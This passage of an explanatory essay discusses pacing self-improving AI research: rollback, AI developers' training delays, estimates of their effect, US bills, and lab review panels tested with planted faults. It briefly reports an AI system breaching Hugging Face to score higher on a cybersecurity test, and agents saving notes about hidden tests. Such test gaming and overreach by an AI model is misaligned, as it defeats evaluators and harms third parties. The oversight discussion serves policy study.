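Rollback, or restoring an approved version, looks safe because someone has already reviewed that version. The nuclear industry's guidance applies similar reasoning to repairs. An operator that returns equipment to its described condition doesn't need to evaluate the repair under Section 50.59, but a temporary workaround needs checking.

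In AI training, rollback is less complete. The laboratory can restore the weights it saved on Monday and lose a few days of computing, but that doesn't delete any notes the agents may have saved about the hidden tests. The agents have also proposed roughly 270 changes since Tuesday, and undoing the accepted ones may bring back other faults they had fixed. The laboratory therefore also has to restore the agents' memory, replace the hidden tests, and decide which of the week's changes to put back.

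### Delays that developers have chosen

Clymer and colleagues based their recommendations on a two-day workshop with 20 people from universities, companies, civil society and government. The first of their two thresholds is the point at which AI agents do most of a developer's research and engineering, so that giving them up would reduce productivity more than laying off half the engineers and researchers. By then, people should understand in detail how the developer trains and tests its systems, and tools for detecting misuse of computing should be in place.

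The second threshold is the point at which agents could quickly reach catastrophic capabilities with little computing power or human help. By then, developers should promptly tell their governments about any catastrophic risks they find, and be able to stop people or AI systems from stealing their software. Clymer and colleagues call the thresholds communication tools, not triggers for action. They warned in 2025 that most of these safeguards would take over two years to prepare.

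In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,386 signatures. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and OpenAI separately called for international standards in September.

Both companies have also delayed training on their own. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman said that a breach at the AI company Hugging Face, part of an AI system's attempt to score higher on a cybersecurity test, had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Anthropic says that no safety or security incident prompted its delay. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), its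 chief executive explains that the next generation of models needed better security and alignment than the company had at the time. Anthropic put off pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that the company would wait longer if necessary.

Anthropic will also try a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research aimed at making future models more capable. For US law, Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

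The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which is probably a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The group also estimates that a 14-day wait after every model would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

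Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate similar delays to superintelligence, 37 days from a 14-day wait and 126 days from a 60-day wait. The total delay can be longer than a single wait because each new model triggers another. But it is less than the sum of the waits, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two estimates agree partly because both use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they aren't independent evidence.

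In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks the 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. He compares it to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. For the sake of argument, he assumes six more generations of Claude, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

Two weeks does very little to slow AI down, but it is more useful as time for reviewers to work. The example laboratory's 18,000-attempt test takes 80 hours of reviewers' time, so one person could finish it during the wait. In six weeks, the laboratory's ten reviewers could evaluate 300 changes. Another advantage of the training delay is that Anthropic tied it to a standard, whereas the 14-day wait ends on a set date and helps only if the company is also prepared to keep the model out of research when the tests go badly.

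### Who would decide under the bills in Congress

Anthropic decides for itself when its standard has been met. Three proposals before Congress, compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), would let the government block dangerous advanced models. All three would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations of advanced models, but none has become law.

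| Proposal | Who would test | Who would decide, and when |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government would have to approve a model before its release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The evaluators would test before internal use and before release; the Commerce Secretary could block a release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The government could block a dangerous model, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |

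MONITOR would come closest to the nuclear model, since a company would need permission before it acted. But it would require that permission at release, when a model may already have done months of research. FRONTIER would require the least of developers. Its original version, introduced in July, relied on audits, incident reports and requirements that varied with a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

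SAFE AI is the only one of the three that deals directly with self-improvement. It would let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or how much computing and other input goes into them. The centre could also require specified levels of "meaningful human oversight", and Hashim and colleagues think this power would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, quotes one of the sponsors as saying that the emergency power to stop a model is for "serious and immediate danger".

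That emergency power would apply almost at once, but most of the bill would take 18 months to come into effect. Anthropic's policy gives an illustration in which effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year, which works out to 27-fold over 18 months. At twice the normal pace, it would grow more than 700-fold over the same period.

The executive branch has acted sooner. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes a federal framework that already works like licensing. As of October, the administration had not published the framework, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered. MONITOR would in effect write this approach into law. A White House body called the SI Force has also given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

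Amodei's own proposal covers more points than any of these. He would require a risk assessment whenever a company begins training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would let the government block training, internal use and release. Lifland supports that power but expects disputed judgement calls, because nobody can yet measure these risks well. Lifland would rather limit how much computing power companies may use for AI research, which a regulator could check without judging each model.

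The bills apply to models and developers, not to the thousands of changes that go into a model, so even if Congress passed all three, a laboratory would still have to decide which changes its own reviewers should see.

### The argument over delay

People who want AI to advance quickly can point to the lives it might save. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent one death in ten, each day of delay would mean about 16,000 more deaths, and six weeks would mean about 690,000.

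Amodei nevertheless argues for slowing down, so that work on preventing the risks has time to catch up. On the figures above, a six-week delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than about one in 12,000. Nobody knows whether six weeks of safety work would achieve that. But if a six-week delay in training postpones powerful AI by only two or three days, the number of lives lost to the delay falls to between 33,000 and 49,000, and a smaller reduction in risk would justify it. A critic can't easily argue both that such delays barely slow AI down and that they set medical progress back by months.

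Rivals are a harder problem. Each company may gain by racing no matter what the others do, even if they would all prefer that everyone slow down. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead over China, though the loss in capability is much smaller if the AI Futures Project is right. A careful company that falls behind may also lose its customers, and therefore its influence over how others build AI.

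Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less worth stealing. That is plausible as long as Chinese developers depend on American work, but a slowdown would give them a reason to depend on it less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the US has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

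How long a lead is enough depends on how long the safety work takes. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, so he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Ginns and colleagues point out that a moratorium works only if every leading developer joins and others can verify it, and they don't expect such an agreement.

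Little of this applies to ordinary change reviews. The example laboratory's five-person panel decides a case in about six days, and 1,980 of the laboratory's 2,000 monthly changes never reach the panel. A competitor that skipped these reviews would save some time, but it would not get months ahead.

The most serious objection to those reviews is that people may not understand what they are approving. Ginns and colleagues observe that safety rules in industries such as nuclear power and aviation assume that people can understand the work, keep up with it and hold someone responsible for it. Self-improving AI undermines all three assumptions. In 2024 an international group of scientists proposed that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and help, but Clymer and colleagues found that nobody had settled what counts as meaningful approval. If reviewers approve whatever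 an agent explains well, prior review adds six days without improving safety.

A laboratory can at least test whether this is happening. Each month, the example laboratory secretly adds two changes with known faults to the panel's work. If the panel approves one, the laboratory withdraws it before it takes effect. If the panel rejects 18 of 20 over ten months, its detection rate for faults of that kind is probably between 68% and 99%. People already understand the planted faults, so the rate for new kinds of fault could be much lower.

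The laboratory also asks the panel to predict a change's test results before seeing them. If the reviewers' predictions are no better than guesses, they don't understand the change well enough to approve it, and the laboratory doesn't use it. Clymer and colleagues similarly want people to understand the safety-critical details of training even after agents take over the work. They also don't want people to rely on AI systems to judge the evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. The prediction requirement will lead the laboratory to reject some real improvements, and probably more as its agents get better.
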